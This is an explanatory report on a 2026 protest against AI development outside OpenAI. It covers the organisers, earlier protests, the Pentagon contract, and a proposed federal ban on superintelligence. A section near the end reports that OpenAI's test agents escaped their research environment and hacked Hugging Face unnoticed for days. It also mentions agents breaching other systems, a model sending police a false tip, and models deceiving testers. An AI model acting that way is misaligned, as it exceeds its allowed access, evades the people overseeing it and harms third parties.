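# The "Freeze AI Now" rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, October 20, 2026

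## The rally and the people who organised it

About two dozen people attended the "Freeze AI Now" rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Tuesday, October 20, 2026. The rally was part of a national walkout, whose organisers asked students and others to leave what they were doing and demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress have set rules for it. Irreplaceable, a US nonprofit launched that August, organised the walkout with a coalition of mostly progressive groups.

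OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes the chatbot ChatGPT and is one of a few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water.

### Outside OpenAI's office

KQED, the Bay Area public broadcaster, published the main account of the rally, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), the same day. One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Neither mentions the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, although that fear takes up much of Irreplaceable's own publicity for the day.

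Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser with Irreplaceable, led the rally. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, also spoke. Michaël Trazzi founded Stop the AI Race, which was a partner in the walkout. Irreplaceable called for a freeze that would last until Congress set rules. Stop the AI Race asks AI companies for a conditional pause, in which each company promises to stop building more powerful models if the other leading companies stop too. Companies could make this promise without a new law. Stop AI, a Bay Area group with a similar name, is a separate organisation that wants advanced AI banned and has blocked OpenAI's doors.

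The rally's exact location is uncertain. KQED puts the office in San Francisco's Bayview district, but other reports give OpenAI's headquarters as 1455 Third Street, which is in Mission Bay, farther north along the same street. KQED most likely named the wrong neighbourhood, since its headline and photo captions call the site the headquarters. The rally may instead have been at another OpenAI building in Bayview, but this is less likely.

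The San Francisco rally was small and, judging by KQED's description, made up of activists, while reporters in Boston and New York wrote mainly about students. It was also milder than a protest at OpenAI's Washington office ten weeks earlier. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 13 students occupied that office for two hours.

### Irreplaceable and its August plan

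KQED describes Irreplaceable's founders as several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labor unions. Their background helps explain why the group treats AI as the kind of political problem that unions and climate campaigns are used to, in which a few companies gain, many people are harmed, and the remedy is a federal law that a mass movement forces through.

On its August home page, Irreplaceable named no founders or large donors. It asked the public to donate through ActBlue, a payment platform that Democratic and progressive campaigns use, and to sign up for text messages. The small print for the texts covers "voter contact" as well as requests for donations, so the group was preparing for electoral work from the beginning. It is unclear how much of its budget comes from small gifts and how much from foundations or unions.

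On the same page, Irreplaceable set out three aims, which it calls a say, a stake and a slowdown. A say means that ordinary Americans, not companies, decide how and where people use AI. A stake means an economy that works for everyone, not only for the AI industry and its executives. A slowdown means preventing the development of AI systems "that pose existential risks to humans and the planet". An existential risk is a danger to humanity's survival or to its whole future. Taken literally, the August wording would not cover systems that pose no such risk, and the group also said there that it wanted AI to speed up science and expand human creativity.

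Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* gave these aims a timetable:

- 2026: build a base of supporters out of existing anger over data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children.
- 2027: form a coalition in which unions and climate, consumer and child safety groups work alongside parents, faith leaders, nurses, teachers and other workers, and agree on a shared federal agenda.
- 2028: press every politician who is seeking votes to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown.
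- 2029: push a new President and Congress to pass federal legislation in their first hundred days.
- 2030: have binding regulations on the books by January 1, including a "legal wall" against AI that endangers people and the planet.

The plan allowed almost three and a half years between the group's launch and the first binding rule. It set no legislative goal for the Congress then sitting and did not mention a freeze. Its steps follow ordinary organising practice, with supporters first, then allies, then candidates and then a bill. But the plan rests on the assumption that the dangerous AI systems will not arrive before 2030.

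### From a slowdown to "Freeze AI Now"

By mid-October, Irreplaceable's slogan had become "Freeze AI Now". The walkout still fitted the group's August plan, since a day of protest is one way to build a base in 2026, but the demand had changed. The group now wanted development to stop first and the rules to come afterwards, and it wanted Congress to act without waiting for a new President. The rallies were two weeks before the November 3 elections, for which the group had set no task in its August plan.

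What happened in between was an unusual September. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, in the form that the group had online on October 14, opened with seven statements under the heading "In their own words". All seven date from September 3 to September 14, 2026. Five came from people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or at its rival Anthropic:

- Evan Hubinger, who heads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.
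- Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.
- Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI (someone who works on making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down".
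- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named losing control of the future to AI as one of two ways that progress could go very badly.

The other two were Senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders. Sanders's remark came with a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

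The selection makes the speakers look more united than they were. In the quoted sentence, Altman warned about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, but he did not call for a halt to anything. Amodei asked for a slower pace, not a freeze. Still, their statements were evidence, independent of the activists' claims, that people inside the companies were frightened.

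Below the quotations, Irreplaceable argued that the people who build AI say it could kill everyone, yet are "racing ahead anyway, betting that we stay quiet". This was the closest the group came to explaining its hurry, but it combined the argument with complaints about jobs, climate and surveillance that were already in its August material. The link between the September statements and the new demand is therefore an inference, but the dates support it well. The August plan did not include a freeze, the statements followed within weeks, and the group's filing code for its freeze petition begins with 2026-09.

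Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, responded to the same news in its *Statement* (2026), issued on September 14. Its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could trust the AI industry to regulate itself, but that people should take its leaders seriously when they call their own technology dangerous. The group was not on the list of walkout partners, so its statement shows that some critics beyond those partners also treated their distrust of AI executives as a reason to act on what the executives were saying.

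Irreplaceable also compared the rally to the one on June 12, 1982, when about a million people filled New York's Central Park to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The group told its supporters, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn". The comparison is loose. June 12 was a Saturday, so most of the marchers had no class or job to walk out of, and the first treaty under which Washington and Moscow eliminated nuclear missiles did not come until 1987. The 1982 rally shows how large a freeze movement can become, but it is weaker evidence that such a movement can get a freeze quickly.

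This doesn't mean the group had dropped its longer plan, which the walkout page still linked to. A freeze is compatible with that plan if it pauses AI development while the movement wins its permanent rules, and Irreplaceable may have meant it that way.

### How the walkout came together

Irreplaceable chose the date, wrote the demand, collected signatures and ran the sign-up, and it left local groups and campuses to hold the events. On October 14, six days before the walkout, it had no public list of sites. It told supporters that it was still confirming them and would direct each person to the nearest one. By October 16, four days before the walkout, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* had a map, a list of 22 sites and a button for anyone who wanted to host a new walkout. Every entry was marked "Details coming soon", and all 22 linked to the same sign-up form.

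The coalition was growing at the same time. There were 18 partner organisations on October 14 and 22 on October 16, after Generation Common Good, New York Communities for Change, Campus Climate Network and the Center for Organizing had joined. Only three of the 22 (Stop the AI Race, Evitable and Humans in Control) appear to work mainly on AI. Most of the others brought members whom they had gathered around something else:

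- climate and environment: Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch and Campus Climate Network
- young voters: Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, among others
- women's rights: Women's March and UltraViolet
- community organising: Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action and New York Communities for Change
- consumer protection: Public Citizen
- labor: National Nurses United, a union of registered nurses

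In its August timetable, Irreplaceable had planned to convene allies in 2027, but by October 2026 the coalition already included nurses, a consumer group and several climate organisations. National Nurses United is the only union on the list, although KQED counts union leaders among the founders. None of the 22 names clearly belongs to a faith body, a parents' association or a child safety group, all of which Irreplaceable planned to bring in during 2027.

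The partner list also shows little about what each partner did. Some may have sent members, while others may have provided only a logo. Stop the AI Race supplied at least a speaker in San Francisco.

### How many cities took part

According to KQED, the walkout reached "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", including locations in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. The figure combines cities and campuses, so it is not a count of cities. A city with four participating universities could count four or five times. KQED gave no source alongside the number. It probably came from the organisers, since a local newsroom could hardly have counted rallies across the country that day.

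The best available check on the figure of 50 is the site list of October 16, which had only 22 entries. Nineteen were campuses and three were community walkouts, in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. The sites were in 19 cities and towns across twelve states and Washington, DC. Nine of the sites were in Massachusetts and Maryland. None were in New York, Florida or California, so the rally outside OpenAI was not on the list four days before it happened.

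The Boston area had more listed sites than planned rallies. On October 16 it had five entries: Boston University, Northeastern University, the University of Massachusetts Boston, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Wellesley College. Two days later, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) added Harvard and Tufts, for a total of seven. But the organisers expected students from all seven at a single gathering outside the Massachusetts State House from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m., along with professors, workers and other residents. A local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, sponsored the gathering. It is not listed among Irreplaceable's 22 national partners, so local hosts could evidently bring in their own allies.

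The event took place much as announced. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026) reported "dozens of people" at the State House. Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, stood among students on the steps and told the crowd that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors". Students left seven campuses for this one rally, so it can fairly be counted as seven walkouts but only one demonstration. The Boston organisers spoke of "several similar events" in major cities, which is a more modest claim than the figure of 50.

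The list kept growing after October 16, which is some evidence for the larger number. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covered walkouts at Fordham University and at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City. Neither had been on the list. Students there talked about losing entry-level jobs to AI and about classmates who can no longer write a basic essay on their own.

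| Place | On the list of October 16? | Reported turnout on October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outside OpenAI | No | About two dozen (KQED) |
| Boston, State House | Five campuses in the area | "Dozens of people" (Daily Hampshire Gazette) |
| SUNY Purchase | No | Dozens of students (News 12 Westchester) |
| Fordham University | No | Walkout reported, no number (News 12 Westchester) |
| Los Angeles and Florida | No | Named as taking part, no number (KQED) |

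These sources give a rough tally of 29 named cities and campuses: the 22 entries of October 16, plus San Francisco, Los Angeles, SUNY Purchase, Fordham, Harvard, Tufts and at least one place in Florida. The seven Boston-area institutions shared one rally, which leaves 23 separate gatherings, most of them known only from an announcement without a time or meeting point. Another 21 sites may well have joined in the last four days, given how quickly the list had first appeared. The total of 50 is plausible as a count of cities and campuses together, but it is unconfirmed, and there were probably fewer separate rallies.

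All the crowds for which there is a figure were small. If each of the fifty gatherings drew two to five dozen people, the national turnout would have been roughly 1,200 to 3,000, but that estimate is based on only three crowds, two of which reporters described only as "dozens".

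## Why the rally was held at OpenAI

As far as is known, the organisers never publicly explained why they held the rally at OpenAI. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what they wrote about the AI industry, from earlier protests at the company's offices and from activists' complaints about OpenAI.

Irreplaceable's public statements give a reason to rally outside an AI company, but not to choose OpenAI over another. On its home page, the group wrote that a handful of tech executives were trying to write humanity's future "in a few rooms in Northern California". But it treated the leading companies much alike. Of the five company insiders quoted on its walkout page, two worked at OpenAI, two worked at Anthropic and one had left both. That November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), joined by Public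 Citizen and two other groups, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants.

### Earlier protests at OpenAI's offices

A better clue is that activists were already in the habit of protesting at OpenAI. They had been doing so for more than two and a half years by October 2026, and one of the first groups, PauseAI, did give its reasons. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause on the most powerful models, called a protest there for February 12, 2024. PauseAI (2024) wrote that OpenAI was trying to build AI smarter than humans, which hundreds of scientists had warned could end humanity. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that developers should hit the brakes if models were improving in ways "that we don't fully understand", and had elsewhere called predicting a model's abilities a "fun guessing game" for OpenAI's staff. PauseAI concluded that OpenAI had met Altman's condition.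 That goes a little too far, since people can understand how a method works and still be unable to predict its results, but it was easy to make this kind of argument against OpenAI because Altman talked so openly about the danger.

About a dozen PauseAI supporters protested at OpenAI again on May 13, 2024, the day the company announced a more advanced model and a week before an international AI summit in Seoul. According to KQED, the group's spokesperson, Liron Shapira, hoped that regulators at the summit would establish that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority. The protesters' signs, however, were addressed to OpenAI's engineers: "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." Like the October 2026 rally, this protest made a demand of governments but took place at a company.

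Stop AI wanted to obstruct OpenAI's work. Before a sit-in planned for October 21, 2024, one of its organisers argued in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could "very easily stop" the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that is smarter than people in general, by repeatedly blocking the entrances of AI offices and data centers. The organiser had a more modest aim for blocking OpenAI's doors, which was to make the group "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract attention. Many other communities would then have to act together to restrict AI. Members blocked the doors repeatedly between October 2024 and February 2025, but blockades on this scale did not stop OpenAI from building models.

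The best-known of these actions took place on February 22, 2025, when members chained and locked the front doors. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* notes that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) adds that police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cut the chain. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests.

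Three people faced charges over the group's protests: Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, the group's co-founders, and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. They admitted stopping OpenAI from doing business. Their defence was necessity, the idea that a person may break a minor law to prevent a much greater and imminent harm. They wanted the trial to publicise that harm. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theater.

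Kirchner missed a hearing on November 21, 2025, and a judge issued an arrest warrant. OpenAI locked down its offices that day after threats that authorities believed had come from Kirchner. Kirchner has since left Stop AI. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from the headquarters. On June 9, 2026, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

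Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Democracy Now! (2026) also reported that Kaufmyn is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. This can only be true of a sentence after conviction, because Reichstadter was already in the county jail without bond in December 2025, six months before the verdict.

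In 2026 the protests at OpenAI became more frequent and their organisers more varied. QuitGPT, a group that promotes a boycott of ChatGPT, held a rally on March 3 over the company's new contract with the Pentagon. No firm count of the attendance exists. Local News Matters (2026) described "a crowd" outside the headquarters, but Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described "a small throng".

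Stop the AI Race then held two Saturday marches for a conditional pause. The first, on March 21, began outside Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people there before the march moved to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The organisers put the turnout at about 200. The second, on July 11, began at OpenAI. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of people gathered there and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

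The August protests took place at OpenAI's offices in other cities. On August 10, as Wilkins reported, more than 30 students came to the building that houses OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them. Sunrise Movement, later a partner in the walkout, organised the occupation with QuitGPT. One sign read "OpenAI bought my Senator", similar in spirit to the "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" sign in San Francisco. Four days later, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, carrying balloons and singing "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes the Bellevue protest as one stop in a national campaign against AI expansion.

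| Date | Organiser and place | Demand or complaint | Turnout | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, May 13, 2024 | PauseAI, San Francisco headquarters | Pause on models more powerful than ChatGPT | About a dozen (KQED) | OpenAI announced a new model that day |
| Saturday, February 22, 2025 | Stop AI, San Francisco headquarters | Shut OpenAI and ban artificial general intelligence | No firm count | Three arrests (FOX 11 Los Angeles); one conviction in June 2026 |
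| Tuesday, March 3, 2026 | QuitGPT, San Francisco headquarters | Opposition to the Pentagon contract | "A crowd" (Local News Matters); "a small throng" (Platformer) | OpenAI had amended the contract the day before |
| Saturday, March 21, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Conditional pause | About 200 (organisers); "dozens" at the first stop (Campbell) | March to all three offices |
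| Saturday, July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Conditional pause | Reports from over 100 to "hundreds" (Hunter) | March to all three offices |
| Monday, August 10, 2026 | Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, Washington office | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | Over 30 (Wilkins) | 13 arrests for unlawful entry |
| Friday, August 14, 2026 | National campaign, Bellevue office | Opposition to AI expansion | No firm count | Protesters entered the lobby |

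The table leaves out two protests whose turnout is unclear: one at OpenAI's developer conference on Tuesday, September 29, and a march from the headquarters on Saturday, November 14.

The rally was most likely held at OpenAI because organisers knew the site and local supporters knew how to get there, although nobody involved has confirmed this. Two of the walkout's partners, Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, had organised protests at OpenAI's offices in the four months before October 20. Stop the AI Race also supplied a speaker for the rally.

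### What the turnout shows

Where figures were reported, weekday protests at OpenAI drew between one dozen and about three dozen people, while Saturday marches drew from 100 to several hundred. The October 20 rally, held on a Tuesday, drew about two dozen, which was typical for a weekday protest.

A rally on September 17 allows a fairer comparison. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on a Thursday morning outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Hundreds had marched under the same "Stop the AI Race" banner on a Saturday less than ten weeks earlier. Public alarm had hardly faded by the September rally, since several of the insiders' warnings that Irreplaceable later quoted had appeared only the week before it. The day of the week and the occasion probably explain most of the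 drop. However, this is only one pair of events, and a software conference might attract fewer AI protesters than an AI company's headquarters.

A successful walkout also produces many small crowds, because people are leaving a class or a job and most stay near their own campus or workplace. A weekend march gathers supporters from a whole region in one place on their day off. Organisers can advertise a march for weeks, whereas the San Francisco walkout was still not on Irreplaceable's public list four days beforehand.

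The demand may also affect who joins. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026) described joining in July because of the "elegance" of the request for a conditional pause, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Irreplaceable's walkout combined complaints about water, jobs, surveillance and extinction. Such a broad message can attract more organisations but put off people like Sloan, though one blog post is not enough to estimate how many people feel the same way.

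The crowd estimates are also uncertain. For March 21, the organisers estimated 200 people and Campbell reported "dozens". Both could be right if people joined along the route, or the organisers may have overestimated. The July estimates start just above 100, so the July march may not have been bigger than the one in March.

The small crowd on October 20 is therefore poor evidence that support had collapsed since July. Nor is it good evidence of growth, since the rally at OpenAI was only about as big as the one outside Dreamforce, despite the walkout's 22 partner organisations.

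### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave activists a new reason to protest when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. These agents ran on experimental models, and OpenAI was supposed to keep them inside its research environment.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed after the rally, hundreds of agents coordinated their actions in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

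For people who fear loss of control, this was a small but real example. For days, the agents did something OpenAI did not want, and nobody at the company stepped in because nobody there knew. The attack then ended and people regained control. The "Rogue Day" action in Bellevue a few weeks later, where protesters dressed as AI agents, was almost certainly a reference to the attack.

How well the incident supports a protest against OpenAI in particular depends on what caused it. California's lawyers say the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If they are right, the fault was largely OpenAI's, and its headquarters was a sensible place to protest. But one company's carelessness is mainly a reason to make that company more careful. The incident better supports an industry-wide freeze if any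 developer would struggle to contain agents like these.

There was some evidence for this second view by October 20. The Irreplaceable Education Fund later collected press reports of similar events for its lawsuit. In September, reporters had described OpenAI agents trying to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gaining access to an Australian government health database. Although the most famous incident involved OpenAI, Anthropic was the company in the news just before the rally, after ABC News reported on October 12 that an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

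The break-in may still have influenced the choice of site, but there is little evidence of this from the rally itself, since neither of the signs KQED quoted mentions rogue agents or hacking.

### The Pentagon contract

The dispute over military work separates OpenAI from Anthropic more clearly. In late February 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow more uses of the company's AI. Anthropic refused. Amodei said the new terms could allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic. KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal late on Friday of the same week.

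OpenAI argued that the US military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting the technology. Altman said that two of the company's most important safety principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department agreed with them and "reflects them in law and policy". On March 2, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI announced that it had added safeguards to the contract.

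Both companies said they opposed the same two uses, but they disagreed about whether terms the Pentagon would accept could rule those uses out. OpenAI's answer was less reassuring to people who doubted the government, because officials can change a policy or reinterpret a law. Niki Dupuis, a San Francisco resident who came to the March 3 protest, told Local News Matters that nothing about the deal had shown that OpenAI's limits were "as strict as Anthropic was". The amendment addressed part of the criticism, but it could not satisfy people who didn't trust either party to keep to the contract.

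The timing made OpenAI look worse. It had signed with the Pentagon just as its rival Anthropic was losing business for refusing, so critics could accuse OpenAI of profiting from Anthropic's stand. The argument continued into the autumn. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. On October 13, a week before the rally, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

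OpenAI's military contract is a good reason to protest there rather than at Anthropic, but it doesn't match the October demand well. The contract covers military use of AI that OpenAI already has, so it could continue even if Congress halted the development of new models. QuitGPT, the group that led the March protest, was also not among Irreplaceable's 22 listed partners. The contract probably made OpenAI a more familiar and more unpopular target, but it probably wasn't the reason for this rally.

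### Congress, rival companies and OpenAI's employees

OpenAI was an indirect target, because the protesters wanted Congress to act. OpenAI can lobby lawmakers and stop its own work, but it cannot pass a law or stop its competitors. The organisers could have protested at a member of Congress's local office without leaving the Bay Area. Other campaigners do take their protests to lawmakers. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), for example, describes Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, at a demonstration on Capitol Hill.

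The rally at OpenAI departed from Irreplaceable's long-term strategy of putting pressure on Congress. In its August plan, Irreplaceable promised that members of Congress who sided with the AI industry would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". The plan did not rely on promises from companies.

OpenAI cannot pass federal law, but the same was true of most of the walkout's listed sites, which were campuses, and of the state legislature where the Boston students met. The organisers were trying to build a movement, so the rally needed to attract supporters and reporters more than it needed to confront the person who will make the decision. A company's headquarters suits that purpose because bystanders immediately understand a sign about unelected tech companies there. ChatGPT has also made OpenAI the AI company that most people have heard of, and KQED named it in its headline.

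A second objection is that OpenAI was only one of several possible companies. Anthropic's headquarters was at 500 Howard Street, according to SFist (2026), and Google DeepMind also had an office in San Francisco. A freeze would have to cover all of them, because if only OpenAI stopped, its rivals could continue. Stop the AI Race addressed this in March and July by marching from one company to the next. That requires a crowd with a free afternoon, and two dozen people on a Tuesday may reasonably have preferred to stay in one place. Still, rallying only at OpenAI made a demand on the whole industry look like a complaint about one company.

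Focusing on one firm and its well-known chief executive also carries a risk. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home, and Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI faced questions afterwards. Peaceful protesters are not to blame for the attack, but those who gather outside OpenAI can expect others to bring it up. They have a practical reason to keep the protest about rules rather than Altman.

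Trazzi and other organisers answer the objection about Congress by arguing that a protest at a company can reach its employees, who can press their leaders. The argument depends on AI companies needing a fairly small number of skilled researchers who are hard to replace. If enough of these researchers object, speak out or threaten to leave, executives have to listen, even when they can ignore a crowd on the sidewalk. PauseAI's signs in 2024 were based on the same idea.

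OpenAI's history offers some evidence that employees can force the company to change a decision. After the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman returned within days. But they used their power to bring Altman back, not to slow the work down. In September 2026 Leo Gao showed that some employees do want to go slower, though the sentence that Irreplaceable quoted from Gao does not suggest that a protest had changed the researcher's mind.

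The argument also suits some demands better than others. Trazzi wants the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to a conditional pause, and told Campbell that once everyone has agreed to it, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". Employees could push an executive to make such a promise. Their help with Irreplaceable's freeze would be less direct, because they cannot vote for a bill in Congress, but they could testify to lawmakers, object to their employer's lobbying, or give the campaign public statements like Gao's. The walkout page had already quoted warnings from insiders.

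If employees are the audience, the day of the protest matters as much as its size. The July march was perhaps ten times bigger than the October rally, but it was on a Saturday, when few employees may have been at work to see it. The October rally was on a Tuesday, so its two dozen protesters had a better chance of meeting staff, though not necessarily of persuading them. At the March 3 protest, also on a Tuesday, a Platformer reporter saw a handful of people who were apparently OpenAI employees walk in and out of the building, "studiously avoiding eye contact".

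## What a freeze on AI would mean

Everyone who joined the walkout asked for a freeze, but the word can refer to several quite different policies. Companies could stop training new models, a process that runs huge amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. They could stop releasing models they have already trained, or builders could stop work on new data centers. A freeze could also combine all three.

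Irreplaceable collected signatures for a petition called "Freeze AI Now". On the page that linked to the petition, Irreplaceable wrote that it was time "for the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". This statement identifies who should decide but doesn't specify what has to stop while they do.

### What the walkout asked for

Local organisers and reporters described the demand in more detail, and their versions differ. KQED reported a demand to pause AI development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails for its development and use. Boston 25 News reported that demonstrators in Boston wanted a national freeze and more public participation in decisions about the technology. The fullest version is in the notice for an October 13 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), which invited people to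 help organise the walkout and described the demand as a pause until "a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits".

All three versions are about AI "development". The word clearly covers training a new frontier model. It probably doesn't cover using models already on sale, so people could presumably keep using ChatGPT during a freeze. Cases between these two are less clear. A company might finish training a model the day before a freeze and want to release it the day after. It might want to train an existing model further to fix a security flaw. A hospital might want to train a small model to read X-rays, which is also AI development, although the organisers' complaints were about large technology companies.

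Data centers are the biggest gap in a freeze on training new models. One of the signs in San Francisco was about the water they use, so some participants probably expected a freeze to stop construction. But a company can build data centers without training anything new, so a freeze on training would not by itself stop construction. Halting construction would not stop training either, because a company can train new models in data centers it already has.

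The organisers addressed Congress, but KQED's version of their demand doesn't include how the pause would start. Congress would set the guardrails during the pause, so a separate step would have to come first. If that step is also an act of Congress, the movement would need one law to stop development and another to let it resume under rules, unless a single bill did both.

The versions also differ on when the freeze would end. "A plan" might be a document that a committee could finish in months, while guardrails from Congress would require legislation. If the freeze had to last until the binding rules in Irreplaceable's longer plan, it could run until January 2030. None of the three versions includes a deadline or a provision for what happens if Congress never agrees on rules, in which case the freeze would become a permanent ban by default. Supporters could reasonably see this as an advantage,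 because delay would hurt AI companies and give them a strong reason to help Congress finish the rules. Without a freeze, the companies can keep building while Congress argues.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a similar idea in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. They announced it on September 3, 2026, in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and introduced it on September 23. Irreplaceable quoted Sanders's remark from the announcement on its walkout page, but the versions of the demand above do not mention the bill.

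The permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban would cover any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had earlier proposed a much lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, included AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. AI that matches people at many tasks is closer to artificial general intelligence, and some people would argue that models on sale in 2026 already qualify. The threshold also depends on whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Press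 reports on the introduced bill all describe AI that exceeds human ability, so the sponsors probably raised the threshold before introducing it, though the reporters may have shortened the definition.

The temporary pause has a numerical threshold. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

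6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line. This isn't a high threshold for 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause would therefore reach well beyond the one or two largest projects.

As Stan describes it, the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

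This end condition is more definite than anything in the walkout's demand, but it gives the President a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. A President who disliked the new department could leave its posts empty, and the pause would continue. AI companies would then lobby for the department to open. A President friendly to the industry could quickly staff it with people who write weak rules, since rules can be clear without being strict.

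One provision could make the bill much broader than its threshold suggests. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much weaker rule. The difference matters because researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests. A ban on any system that can deceive might reach products that millions of people use, but those products could stay if the bill only requires the department to watch for deception.

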